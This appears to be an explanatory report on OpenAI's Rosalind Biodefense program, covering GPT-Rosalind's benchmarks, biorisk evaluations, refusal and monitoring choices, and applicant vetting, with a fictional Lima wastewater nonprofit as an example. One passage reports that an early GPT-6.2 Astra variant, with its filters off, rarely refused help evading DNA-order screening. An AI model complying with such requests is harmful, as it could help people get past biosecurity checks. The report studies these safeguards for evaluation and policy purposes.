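# OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program and government access to GPT-Rosalind

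## What OpenAI announced in May 2026

On May 29, 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, launched a program called Rosalind Biodefense. Under the program, OpenAI pays for vetted outside developers to use GPT-Rosalind to build tools against pandemics and biological attack. GPT-Rosalind is a series of AI models for life-sciences research that OpenAI offers only to organizations it has approved. The same day, it opened GPT-Rosalind to selected U.S. government and allied partners. Both steps concern biodefense, which means preventing, detecting and responding to biological threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate.

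OpenAI's announcement, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, offers accepted developers sponsored access, meaning that OpenAI covers the cost of their use of the model, and "launch support", which the company did not explain. The application page, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, describes the sponsorship as free use of the API, the interface through which a developer's own software sends requests to the model. That suits a team building software on top of GPT-Rosalind better than a scientist who only wants to ask it questions.

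Universities, nonprofits, government-affiliated bodies and companies anywhere in the world can apply. OpenAI asks for "mission-driven" companies in the announcement and "small-to-midsized" ones on the application page. The form covers biosecurity and access controls as well as the project itself. OpenAI wants work on epidemiological modeling (estimating how a disease will spread), early detection and screening, and non-pharmaceutical interventions (measures that slow transmission without medicine, such as masks, clean air or distancing).

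The first developers OpenAI named included Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which works on synthesis screening, the practice of checking orders for custom DNA and the people who place them before a manufacturer produces the DNA. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* lists SecureDNA as another organization using the model for the same purpose.

Government access is for U.S. and allied partners with "approved public health and biodefense missions". OpenAI offered the free usage to developers and did not say who pays for government use. Intended uses include early-warning systems, outbreak planning and medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostics used against a biological threat).

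OpenAI named three institutions in this part of the announcement. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, the only government laboratory among them, belongs to the U.S. Department of Energy and combines AI with supercomputer simulation and laboratory testing to design countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory is a university research center that works largely for the government and plans to build GPT-Rosalind into a platform for engineering proteins. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is an international body that funds vaccine development. The list included no federal health agency, but *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI had briefed the White House and several agencies and was moving to bring in some with a public-health focus.

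### Why OpenAI restricts the model

Much of biology is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology treats made-to-order DNA as an example in *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. A laboratory studying an enzyme can send a sequence to a manufacturer and receive the DNA by post, which saves a lot of bench work. Someone with bad intentions could try to order from the same company. The synthesis machine works the same way in both cases, so any protection has to come from checking the order and the customer.

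An AI model that reasons well about biology raises the same difficulty. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the abilities that speed up research, such as interpreting biological data or guiding experiments, could also help people with little expertise recreate known threats or help skilled people make weapons. It added that the need for a laboratory and sensitive materials is still a barrier, though not an absolute one. For the general public, OpenAI trains its models to explain dual-use subjects such as virology and genetic engineering only at a high level, and to withhold step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory troubleshooting.

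Much of the burden of that caution falls on defenders. A team developing a vaccine asks about the same viruses as the people OpenAI wants to stop, and often needs the same level of detail. The uses OpenAI welcomes in Rosalind Biodefense include "protocol design support", or help planning the steps of an experiment, and a model trained to avoid actionable steps would be bad at this. Trusted access is meant to get around the problem. OpenAI releases a capability only to users it has checked and who accept conditions, so it screens mainly by who is asking.

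### High and Critical capability

OpenAI decides how much caution a model needs under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that dates from December 2023, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The definitions here come from version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025. The policy covers only what the company calls severe harm, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three areas where it thinks AI could cause such harm: biology and chemistry together, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical.

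In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". To judge whether help is "counterfactual", OpenAI compares what a person could do with the model to what they could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Help still counts if a rival's chatbot already gave it in 2025, because no such chatbot existed in 2021. At this level, OpenAI fears more frequent terrorism by groups or individuals using known agents.

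A model counts as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". OpenAI's benchmark for this is a new agent comparable to those in the most dangerous class defined by the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which kill many of the people they infect and spread easily. The second is that the model, once connected to tools and equipment, can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. High concerns help given to novices, while Critical concerns help given to experts or a model acting without people, with a possible toll in the millions. OpenAI summarizes High as amplifying existing pathways to severe harm and Critical as opening "unprecedented new pathways".

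The two thresholds also carry different obligations. A High model needs strong security controls, and OpenAI may not release it until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of misuse. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In April 2025 the company had not yet worked out what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, and its rule was to halt further development until it had. If a model reached Critical in biology, OpenAI was also to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. Rosalind Biodefense looks like an early start on that kind of work, because OpenAI did not designate any model Critical in any area until Astra, on September 1, 2026, and *Path to Astra* gives it that designation for cybersecurity, not biology.

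The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside experts contribute to the assessments, but OpenAI sets the thresholds and can change them. On May 28, 2026, the day before the biodefense announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August 18. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.) The wording above applied when the program began, and later models may face a different test.

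### From the June 2025 warning to the program

OpenAI had begun preparing almost a year earlier. On June 18, 2025, it warned that it expected its coming models to reach the High threshold in biology, which o3, its strongest reasoning model at the time, had not reached. It also announced a biodefense summit for July and said it was working out rules for giving vetted institutions "maximally helpful models", for instance to develop diagnostics and countermeasures. OpenAI was therefore planning trusted access in biology before it treated any of its models as High. It also listed defenses it wanted society to build outside AI models, including stronger synthesis screening and earlier detection of new pathogens. In May 2026 it named both as fields in which it would sponsor developers.

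Within a month, on July 17, 2025, OpenAI released the expected model, ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which reports the model's evaluations and safeguards, OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was acting as a precaution.

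OpenAI switched on its safeguards for ChatGPT agent because it could not rule out that the model could give novices meaningful biological assistance, but it had not found that the model could. Fortune (2025) accurately reported that ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk, but went beyond OpenAI's findings by saying the model can give novices such assistance. OpenAI soon took the same precaution with gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 release, according to that model's system card. In May 2026, OpenAI was still careful to describe ChatGPT agent as the first model it had "treated as" High.

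GPT-Rosalind followed on April 16, 2026. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presented it as a model for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine (turning laboratory findings into treatments). OpenAI named it after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA. Early customers included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI applied its June 2025 plan for vetted access to this commercial product, admitting only qualified business customers in the United States. They had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit use to approved people in secure systems.

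Six weeks later, OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense and a way for governments to get access to GPT-Rosalind. These changed who could seek access more than what the model could do. For example, an epidemiology group in Nairobi could not have become a customer in April, but in May it could apply for sponsorship. OpenAI also promised to share more about its wider biodefense strategy in the following weeks, and on June 4 it published an action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026).

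### Commitments and hopes

On May 29, OpenAI made a few limited commitments, most of them easy to check. It would pay for accepted developers to use GPT-Rosalind, give them launch support, and extend access to selected government and allied partners. It did not say how much it would spend, how many developers it would accept, or how long the free use would last. It also said that it was looking to support more organizations and expected to widen government access over time, but it presented these as intentions and gave no dates.

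OpenAI calls the idea behind the program defensive acceleration, which means getting advanced AI to the people who build society's defenses so that defense gains more than attack. Beyond providing access, the company expressed only hopes that developers' tools would strengthen preparedness before the next threat appears, and that government teams would get better at early warning, outbreak response and developing countermeasures. These are plausible uses for a model that reads the literature quickly and can work with biological data. But before a sponsored account helps anyone detect an outbreak sooner, a developer has to build a tool that works, and a health agency has to adopt it and act on its warnings. OpenAI controls the account and can help with the tool, but the rest depends on developers and health agencies.

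The partners' statements were cautious. Gary Abel, co-founder and chief scientist of Fourth Eon, wrote that the organization was "excited to test" the model. OpenAI said that Johns Hopkins "intends to integrate" it. Shankar Sundaram, who directs the Bioresilience Incubator at Livermore, said that the laboratory was examining how such tools can help scientists interpret data and pick stronger candidates, and that the efforts "may help strengthen" the scientific basis for biodefense. CEPI was to use GPT-Rosalind in its 100 Days Mission, an effort to have vaccines ready within 100 days of recognizing a new threat. OpenAI mentioned the Ebola outbreak under way at the time in connection with CEPI's work, but did not claim that the model had contributed to a vaccine.

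The announcement reported no results. It included no finished tool, no comparison of a partner's work with and without GPT-Rosalind, and no countermeasure that the model helped to find. That is normal for a launch, when partners are just starting. The most concrete laboratory result from OpenAI that Buntz could point to involved GPT-5, a general-purpose model. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks reported that an automated laboratory driven by GPT-5 had cut the cost of making proteins without living cells by about 40%. Buntz cautioned that this figure reflects the whole setup, including the robots and the people who prepared the samples, more than the model.

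OpenAI asks each applicant to explain "what success looks like" for the proposed project, but in May it set no measure of success for the program as a whole.

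## GPT-Rosalind, the model behind the program

Every developer OpenAI accepts gets an account with access to GPT-Rosalind, so the program's value depends on how good the model is at biology and on which questions it answers. OpenAI released the first version on April 16, 2026, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on June 3 (five days after the biodefense announcement) and GPT-Rosalind-6 on October 30.

### How OpenAI makes it

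GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is based on GPT-5.5, OpenAI's main general-purpose reasoning model at the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained that model further on data "related to beneficial life sciences capability". The card gives no other details about the data, except that OpenAI did not train the model specifically on virology or on creating biological threats. The model's abilities outside biology are comparable to those of GPT-5.5, so a team can also use it to write ordinary software.

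The first version had the same general purpose. Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026) reported that OpenAI had trained it on common biology workflows, while most big technology companies took a more generic approach to science models. Yunyun Wang, who leads OpenAI's life-sciences products, told reporters that the company had two obstacles in mind: decades of genome sequencing and protein research have produced more data than one person can take in, and biology has split into many highly specialized subfields. Joy Jiao, OpenAI's life sciences research lead, emphasized better basic reasoning in fields like biochemistry and genomics, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

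OpenAI then connects the model to tools, so it can look up a gene in a database or run an analysis program on a laboratory's own data. Without tools, a language model relies on what it learned in training, which goes out of date and which it can get wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* described two plugins for Codex, the company's coding agent. One retrieves scientific evidence with its sources, and the other processes DNA and RNA sequencing data. Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) reported that the model can access more than 50 databases.

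OpenAI's demonstration followed a scientist studying tumor DNA from blood samples. The sequencing plugin turned the records into an interactive notebook, which highlighted one mutation in the cancer gene KRAS. The research plugin retrieved what is known about drugs that block the mutated protein and resistance to those drugs. The scientist could then inspect the mutated spot in a 3D structure before deciding what to do next. A team studying a new virus would follow much the same steps with different data.

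Any Codex user can install both plugins, and approved customers can also run them with GPT-Rosalind instead of a general model. OpenAI has since made Rosalind the brand for its whole life-sciences offering. Its product page, *Rosalind*, lists the model alongside a workspace called Rosalind Workbench.

### How much better it is at useful work

OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with GPT-5.5 on four tests of research skill. The scores below are the percentage of tasks each model got right on a single attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text a model produces, so using fewer usually makes an answer faster and cheaper.

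| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Tokens used by GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 27.5% | 25.1% | 7.2% fewer |
| GeneBench (genomics) | 21.6% | 20.4% | 31% fewer |
| LifeSciBench (applied research) | 63.4% | 58.8% | 3.3% more |
| Labwork Bench (laboratory work) | 63.2% | 55.8% | 5.3% fewer |

MedChemBench covers the work of turning a molecule into a drug. The model has to read chemical structures, predict how potent or toxic a compound will be and how the body will handle it, and choose how to improve a candidate. In GeneBench, the model works as an agent on realistic data. It has to plan an analysis, check the quality of the data, build a statistical model, make corrections and reach an answer a scientist could base a decision on. One bad choice early can spoil the result, which may be why both models fail about four times in five.

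OpenAI drew the LifeSciBench tasks from practicing researchers and had outside experts judge the work. The tasks include weighing evidence, designing experiments and communicating results. Labwork Bench tests whether a model can link a change in a laboratory procedure to its effect on the outcome, which scientists need to know when an experiment fails. OpenAI built it from proprietary data, so the answers should not have been in the models' training data.

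GPT-Rosalind-5.5 leads on all four, but by small margins, the largest being 7.4 points on Labwork Bench. On GeneBench it leads by 1.2 points, and the card reports no margins of error, so that difference could be chance. OpenAI advertises the GeneBench result as a 53.7% increase in performance per token. Dividing each model's score by the average number of tokens it used gives exactly that figure, and nearly all of the increase comes from shorter output. A team running thousands of analyses could therefore expect to use fewer tokens, but not to get many more correct results.

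The four tests are also geared mostly toward the drug industry. None focuses on detecting outbreaks, modeling how a disease spreads or screening DNA orders, the kinds of work Rosalind Biodefense sponsors. The scores are more useful to a group developing vaccines or drugs than to an epidemiologist.

### What the risk tests measured

The system card includes six more tests, which OpenAI used to judge how dangerous the model's knowledge could be. OpenAI also ran them on GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of GPT-5.5 that uses roughly ten times as much computing to produce its answers.

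| Test | What it measures | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Correcting errors in commonly published laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% | none given |
| TroubleshootingBench | Correcting errors in unpublished protocols that rely on hands-on experience | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% | none given |
| Biorisk knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on laboratory knowledge that is hard to find | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% | none given |
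| Virology troubleshooting | Picking the causes of failed virology experiments, and the fixes | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% | none given |
| Protein-binding prediction | Telling proteins that bind a target from close lookalikes that do not | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
| DNA design | Designing DNA that binds a given protein better than a free program's designs | 13.6% | 13.8% | 16.5% | 80% |

OpenAI scored the consensus of 32 answers for biorisk knowledge, but for protein binding it gave credit if any of four attempts was correct.

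OpenAI wrote that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 equals or beats GPT-5.5, the general model it came from, on every test except virology troubleshooting. OpenAI's tables also show lower scores on ProtocolQA and DNA design, but the differences are tiny (about one question out of 108 on ProtocolQA), so the mistake hardly matters. The virology result matters more for a biodefense program. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is not a virology specialist, and it scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on the only test devoted to the subject.

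GPT-Rosalind-5.5's clearest gain is on TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols they had used, then described three realistic mistakes for each and the failed result that followed. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 beat GPT-5.5 by 9.2 points and also beat GPT-5.5 Pro, so the extra training produced a score that ten times the computing did not. TroubleshootingBench measures nearly the same skill as Labwork Bench. OpenAI reasonably counts the improvement as a benefit in one half of the card and as a risk in the other.

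### Why 50%?

OpenAI designed the protein-binding test to be hard. It gives the model five very similar proteins, all intended to attach to the same spot on a target. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, rates all five as likely to bind, but only one did in laboratory experiments. The model gets the predicted 3D structures, a computer and a web browser, but OpenAI does not tell it how many of the five work. This is part of the difficulty, because someone who knew that exactly one binds could guess correctly a fifth of the time.

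OpenAI set its level of concern at 50% because biological projects involve many steps and errors compound. If a project has five steps that must all succeed, and four of them work 90% of the time but the fifth works only 3% of the time, the whole project succeeds about 2% of the time. If the fifth step's success rate rises to 50%, the project succeeds about a third of the time. OpenAI hypothesizes that a model changes what people can do only once its success rate at each step is fairly high.

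The argument supports a high threshold, but not 50% over 30%. It is also strongest when each attempt is expensive. A laboratory that can test hundreds of candidates at once may need only a few to work, so a much lower success rate could be enough. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 3.1%, which would also fall far short of a 30% threshold, but the choice of threshold would matter a great deal for a model scoring 20% or 30%.

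The DNA-design threshold is easier to justify. OpenAI asked the models to design DNA that binds strongly to one of 11 transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off, and compared the designs with those of a free program called Ledidi. Other computer models estimated the binding, which was not measured in a laboratory. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 won about one comparison in seven, so Ledidi is the better choice for this task.

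### Why High but not Critical

OpenAI concluded that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had reached High capability in biology and chemistry. The High threshold concerns help for novices, who mostly lack the practical know-how that the troubleshooting and knowledge tests measure. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High, and a version with more biology training and similar or better scores could hardly rank lower. The company was less tentative than it had been about ChatGPT agent in 2025, writing that the evaluations "met our threshold for High capability", although elsewhere in the card it went back to saying that it was "treating" the launch as High.

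A model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is helping an expert create a dangerous new agent. The protein and DNA tests come closest to measuring this, since they require biological design beyond what existing tools offer, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was far below both thresholds. The second is completing the whole process of making a threat without human help. None of the six tests measures this, so the card offers no direct evidence on it. OpenAI's later *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers its newest general models, distinguishes more explicitly between the tests that bear on High and those that bear on Critical, with a separate section for each.

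For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI changed several of the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) keeps medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied research among the benefit evaluations but has no section on Labwork Bench, where GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had its largest lead. The four risk tests on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting remain. In place of protein-binding prediction and DNA design there are four new ones:

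- packaging of the AAV capsid, the protein shell of a virus widely used to deliver gene therapies
- the function of SHP2, a human signaling protein
- whether coronaviruses can enter cells through ACE2, the receptor that the COVID-19 virus uses
- how plasmids (small rings of DNA in bacteria) evolve alongside the viruses that infect bacteria

The new tests seem closer to real questions about viruses and how they change. But OpenAI dropped the only two tests for which it had published a threshold, so the results can't be compared with version 5.5 where a comparison would be most useful. The addendum also has sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In June, OpenAI covered both in a few sentences and relied on its existing assessment of GPT-5.5 for self-improvement.

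### What the model refuses, and what OpenAI blocks

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 differs from GPT-5.5 more in its refusals than in its knowledge. OpenAI limits its general models to high-level answers on dual-use biology. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published with GPT-5 in August 2025, describes how the company trains for dual-use questions. The model learns to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, rather than to refuse or comply according to the question.

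OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries", except for malicious requests that would meaningfully enable someone to make a biological weapon. It also kept GPT-5.5's refusals on cyberattacks. OpenAI describes the trusted-access structure around the model as the primary safeguard.

Questions that fall under both rules are difficult. A sophisticated request can be useful to a weapon maker and also part of someone's job. Whether it is malicious depends on the person's purpose, which the model can judge only from the text of the conversation. An alarming question is more likely to be innocent if it comes from an approved institution, but a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen login would also get the benefit of the doubt.

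GPT-Rosalind-5.5 also lacks the real-time blocking that OpenAI uses for its more widely distributed flagship models. In the model's card, OpenAI wrote that "we are not deploying automated monitors for real-time blocking of potentially unsafe generations". OpenAI still monitors how customers use the model and can revoke their access, but it may act only after the user has the answer.

This choice is reasonable because a strict filter would probably also block many of the defenders the program is meant to help. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that some legitimate work can be judged only in context, which is hard to do in the second before an answer appears. But if the model fails to refuse a malicious request, no automatic safeguard stops the answer from reaching the user.

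Refusal training can weaken from one model version to the next. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that also wrote the virology questions in OpenAI's risk tests, examined the general model GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on November 17, 2026. One of its tests asks for help getting around the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant with its biological classifiers (the automated filters) switched off rarely refused, although an earlier model tested the same way had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time. Every variant with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters would have caught the problem in this case. The result does not show that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a different model, has the same weakness, but GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had no such filters to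 catch a failure in its refusal training.

Version 5.5 had no real-time blocking, but GPT-Rosalind-6 may have it. In June, OpenAI described the model's limits under the heading "Model-level boundaries against harmful biological and cyber assistance". The corresponding heading in the October addendum is "Model behavior and system safeguards". System safeguards usually means filters and monitors that run outside the model, so the new wording suggests that OpenAI added some, or at least gave them more weight. It does not establish that OpenAI turned on real-time blocking.

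### What advantage remains over GPT-6.2

Extra training in biology gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 a lead of one to seven points over GPT-5.5, but general models have since improved by much more. MedChemBench, which OpenAI used in June to show what GPT-Rosalind could do, was used in November to showcase general models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit on its 99 problems, against 58.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures aren't comparable with June's 27.5% because OpenAI scored the test differently, but the 26-point gap between the two general models gives an idea of how fast such models are improving.

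The improvement is uneven. IT之家's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026) described one problem in which the model had to assemble a molecule while preserving an 18-atom ring. GPT-6 Astra, the previous flagship, got it right all ten times, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten times and built a ring with only 15 atoms. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 95.4% of the credit on structures in general, but only about half on choosing between compounds and predicting their measured properties, which a team looking for a drug has to do. OpenAI cautioned that the results do not establish whether a model can discover drugs or improve laboratory decisions, and that the models may have seen some of the published material before.

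General models have also moved into protein design, one of the uses OpenAI's biodefense partners had in mind for GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, reported designs made with reasoning and ordinary code. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gave the laboratory figures in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind five targets, and 35 of the 322 tested in the laboratory (10.9%) did bind. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized protein-design model, had reported 19%. GPT-6.2's designs also relied on specialized models to supply the amino-acid sequences and select which designs to test. Still, at least one design worked for each target, and the low success rate was good enough because the laboratory could test many candidates.

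SecureBio found mixed changes in the biological abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest general model, and no distinct step up from earlier models. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes two pandemic scientists who tried to get new threat ideas from a version without safeguards and judged that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative ways. OpenAI also included a test closer to the second condition for Critical, in which the firm Sequitur Research had the model carry out weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without human steering. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

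A defender who can get an ordinary GPT-6.2 account therefore has less reason than in June to want GPT-Rosalind, especially version 5.5, for its knowledge. GPT-Rosalind-6 probably builds on the GPT-6 generation, as its name suggests, so it should have closed much of the gap with GPT-6.2. The tools are also less of a reason to seek access than they seem, because anyone can use the two Codex plugins.

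GPT-Rosalind's most lasting advantage is likely to be that it answers detailed questions a general model would refuse. With its full safeguards on, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request in SecureBio's test about getting around DNA screening. A company that builds screening software has a legitimate reason to ask what its product might miss. Whether GPT-Rosalind would help depends on how well it can distinguish that company's question from the same question asked by someone trying to evade screening.

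One experiment would separate the two possible advantages. OpenAI could give the same defensive tasks to GPT-Rosalind-6, the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. The difference between the two GPT-6.2 results would show how much the safeguards reduce performance, and any lead GPT-Rosalind-6 had over the version without safeguards would suggest that its specialist training helps. OpenAI already has the version without safeguards, since it gave it to SecureBio.

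## How applicants are vetted and sponsored

GPT-Rosalind answers detailed biology questions that OpenAI's general models avoid, so the program's safety depends heavily on who gets an account. To show how OpenAI decides, this section applies its actual rules to a fictional case. The applicant is a nonprofit in Lima, Peru, with six employees, that is building a tool to monitor wastewater. Infected people shed viral genetic material into the sewers, including people who never see a doctor. The nonprofit has no laboratory of its own, but it receives sequencing data from the city's treatment plants. It wants the tool to pick out unusual viruses and explain them to the health department.

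### The application

On the application form, OpenAI asks who is involved, what they plan to do, when and where they will do it, and why it matters. The form has fourteen boxes for long answers of up to 2,500 characters each, or roughly 400 words. Six are about the project, three about the support the applicant wants, two about responsible use and biosecurity, one about security and access controls, and two about the team and its readiness.

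Applicants also have to explain why AI is "meaningfully useful" for the work, which may be the hardest part for the nonprofit because ordinary software can already match a viral sequence against a database. The nonprofit would do better to propose a task that such software handles badly, like reading the research on a strange match and drafting an explanation that a health official can act on. The public benefit is easier to argue, since a few days' extra warning could matter a lot in a city of about ten million people.

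OpenAI also asks for a rough budget, including what the team could accomplish "with different levels of funding". The program offers free API use and launch support, though that wording may suggest a cash grant. A sensible answer would estimate how much the nonprofit would use the model if it covered three treatment plants, or thirty. Without sponsorship, the nonprofit would pay OpenAI's published prices for GPT-Rosalind, which took effect on October 5, 2026.

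There is no deadline, and OpenAI reviews proposals on a rolling basis. It contacts applicants who qualify and tells the rest that it can't give detailed feedback because of the number of applications. Those applicants may submit a complete revised proposal.

If OpenAI turned the nonprofit down, the team might not know whether the reviewer disliked the science, couldn't confirm that the organization exists, or doubted that six people could keep an account secure. Each problem needs a different fix. OpenAI's reason is partly fair, because explaining every refusal takes time and a detailed account of a failed security check could coach a dishonest applicant. But naming the broad ground for refusal would take a few seconds and reveal little.

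### What OpenAI checks

According to the system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI reviews whether an applicant has a legitimate mission in the life sciences or a related field, a credible use for the model, appropriate governance of its research and operations, and the ability to control access safely. In October, OpenAI kept trust-based access as one of its safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-6.

The nonprofit should do well on mission and use, since disease surveillance is one of the fields OpenAI wants to sponsor. Governance is harder because the nonprofit has only a small board and a programmer who manages its passwords, while a university can cite a biosafety committee and a security office. The nonprofit can write down who may use the model, for what purposes, and who checks that use. But OpenAI doesn't define "appropriate" governance, so the nonprofit can't tell how much would be enough.

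Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening. OpenAI uses these checks to confirm that an applicant is genuine and to keep out "fraudulent, insufficiently attributable, or otherwise unsuitable actors". "Insufficiently attributable" presumably means OpenAI could not trace misuse to a responsible person or organization.

OpenAI did not list the records it consults. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) recommends checking U.S. government lists of sanctioned people, foreign terrorist organizations and companies under export restrictions, along with convictions under biological weapons laws. Such records are objective and quick to check, but they include only people a government has already identified.

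Government bodies have a separate route. OpenAI describes business verification as a check on non-government applicants. Government access is limited to missions in biosecurity, biosafety, public-health preparedness and biodefense. In its June action plan, OpenAI added that government work would have a bounded mission, authorized users, strong data protections and expert review of the scientific output. Expert review guards against an agency acting on a wrong answer, which is a separate danger from misuse.

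OpenAI would have to select Lima's health department as an allied partner, so the department could not just sign up alongside the nonprofit. The announcement did not define "allied". Government-affiliated groups can also apply for sponsorship as developers, so a public laboratory may be able to choose either route.

### The gain-of-function exclusion

OpenAI does not approve "designing, planning, optimizing, conducting, or troubleshooting dangerous gain-of-function research". This rule appears in a footnote to the action plan's passage on early-warning systems, but its wording covers approved uses in general. Because it includes planning, it applies to work done only on a computer as well as to lab work.

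OpenAI relies on the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research in Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The order defines it as work on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease by making it more harmful or more transmissible. The work must also be work that could have significant consequences for society, and it must aim for or achieve at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a vaccine less effective, changing which hosts the agent can infect, or helping it evade detection.

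The nonprofit's staff need to know whether a mutation already circulating in Lima would make their test miss a virus. Studying existing sequences for that purpose should be fine, but asking GPT-Rosalind to design a harder-to-detect virus to challenge the test could fall under the exclusion for evading detection, even if the motive were the same. A vaccine developer who wants to prepare for future variants faces a similar problem. For access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI judges whether the consequences could be "significant".

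OpenAI did not explain why it borrowed this definition. Its U.S. government partners already work with it, and using it means OpenAI doesn't have to invent its own standard for a long-running scientific dispute. But the footnote also covers "any successor U.S. government framework", so a new policy in Washington could change what the team in Lima may ask.

### After approval

OpenAI checks the organization, but the organization checks most of its own people.

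| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Confirming that the organization is genuine | OpenAI |
| Judging the project and the applicant's safeguards | OpenAI |
| Choosing which employees may use the model | Customer |
| Preparing those employees and guarding against insiders | Customer |
| Removing people who no longer need access | Customer |
| Monitoring use for signs of misuse | OpenAI |
| Narrowing or ending the organization's access | OpenAI |

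A customer must limit access to people with a legitimate need and give them no more than their work requires. It also needs strong identity checks at login and different permissions for different roles. For institutional applications, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a help page with the general rules for customers, also requires that the applicant be a verified member with authority to represent the organization, and that a verified owner or administrator accept the terms before OpenAI activates the account. After that, an administrator can add approved colleagues by email.

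Employers usually know their staff better than OpenAI does, so this division of work is reasonable. It works less well in a very small organization. In Lima, one programmer might be the applicant, the administrator and the person responsible for catching a dishonest insider.

Users seem more likely to break the general rules by mistake than to commit sabotage. OpenAI lets API customers use GPT-Rosalind in internal research tools, but not in customer-facing products or in their own services that give outsiders access to it. If the wastewater tool passed questions from health officials to GPT-Rosalind, it would probably break this rule. The rule makes sense because without it, OpenAI could vet six people in Lima and end up serving hundreds of others it hadn't vetted.

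But Rosalind Biodefense exists to help developers build tools for others to use, and OpenAI said in the launch announcement it wanted to help create "products and interventions". The general rules make no exception for the program, though sponsored developers may have separate terms. Even without an exception, the nonprofit could analyze the data in-house and send the city a finished report. It could also use GPT-Rosalind to write software that runs without the model.

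### Monitoring and revocation

Four months after approval, the nonprofit hires a contractor, who uses the nonprofit's account to ask how to grow respiratory viruses in a laboratory. The contractor may just be curious, but the nonprofit told OpenAI that it has no laboratory, so the questions don't fit the approved project.

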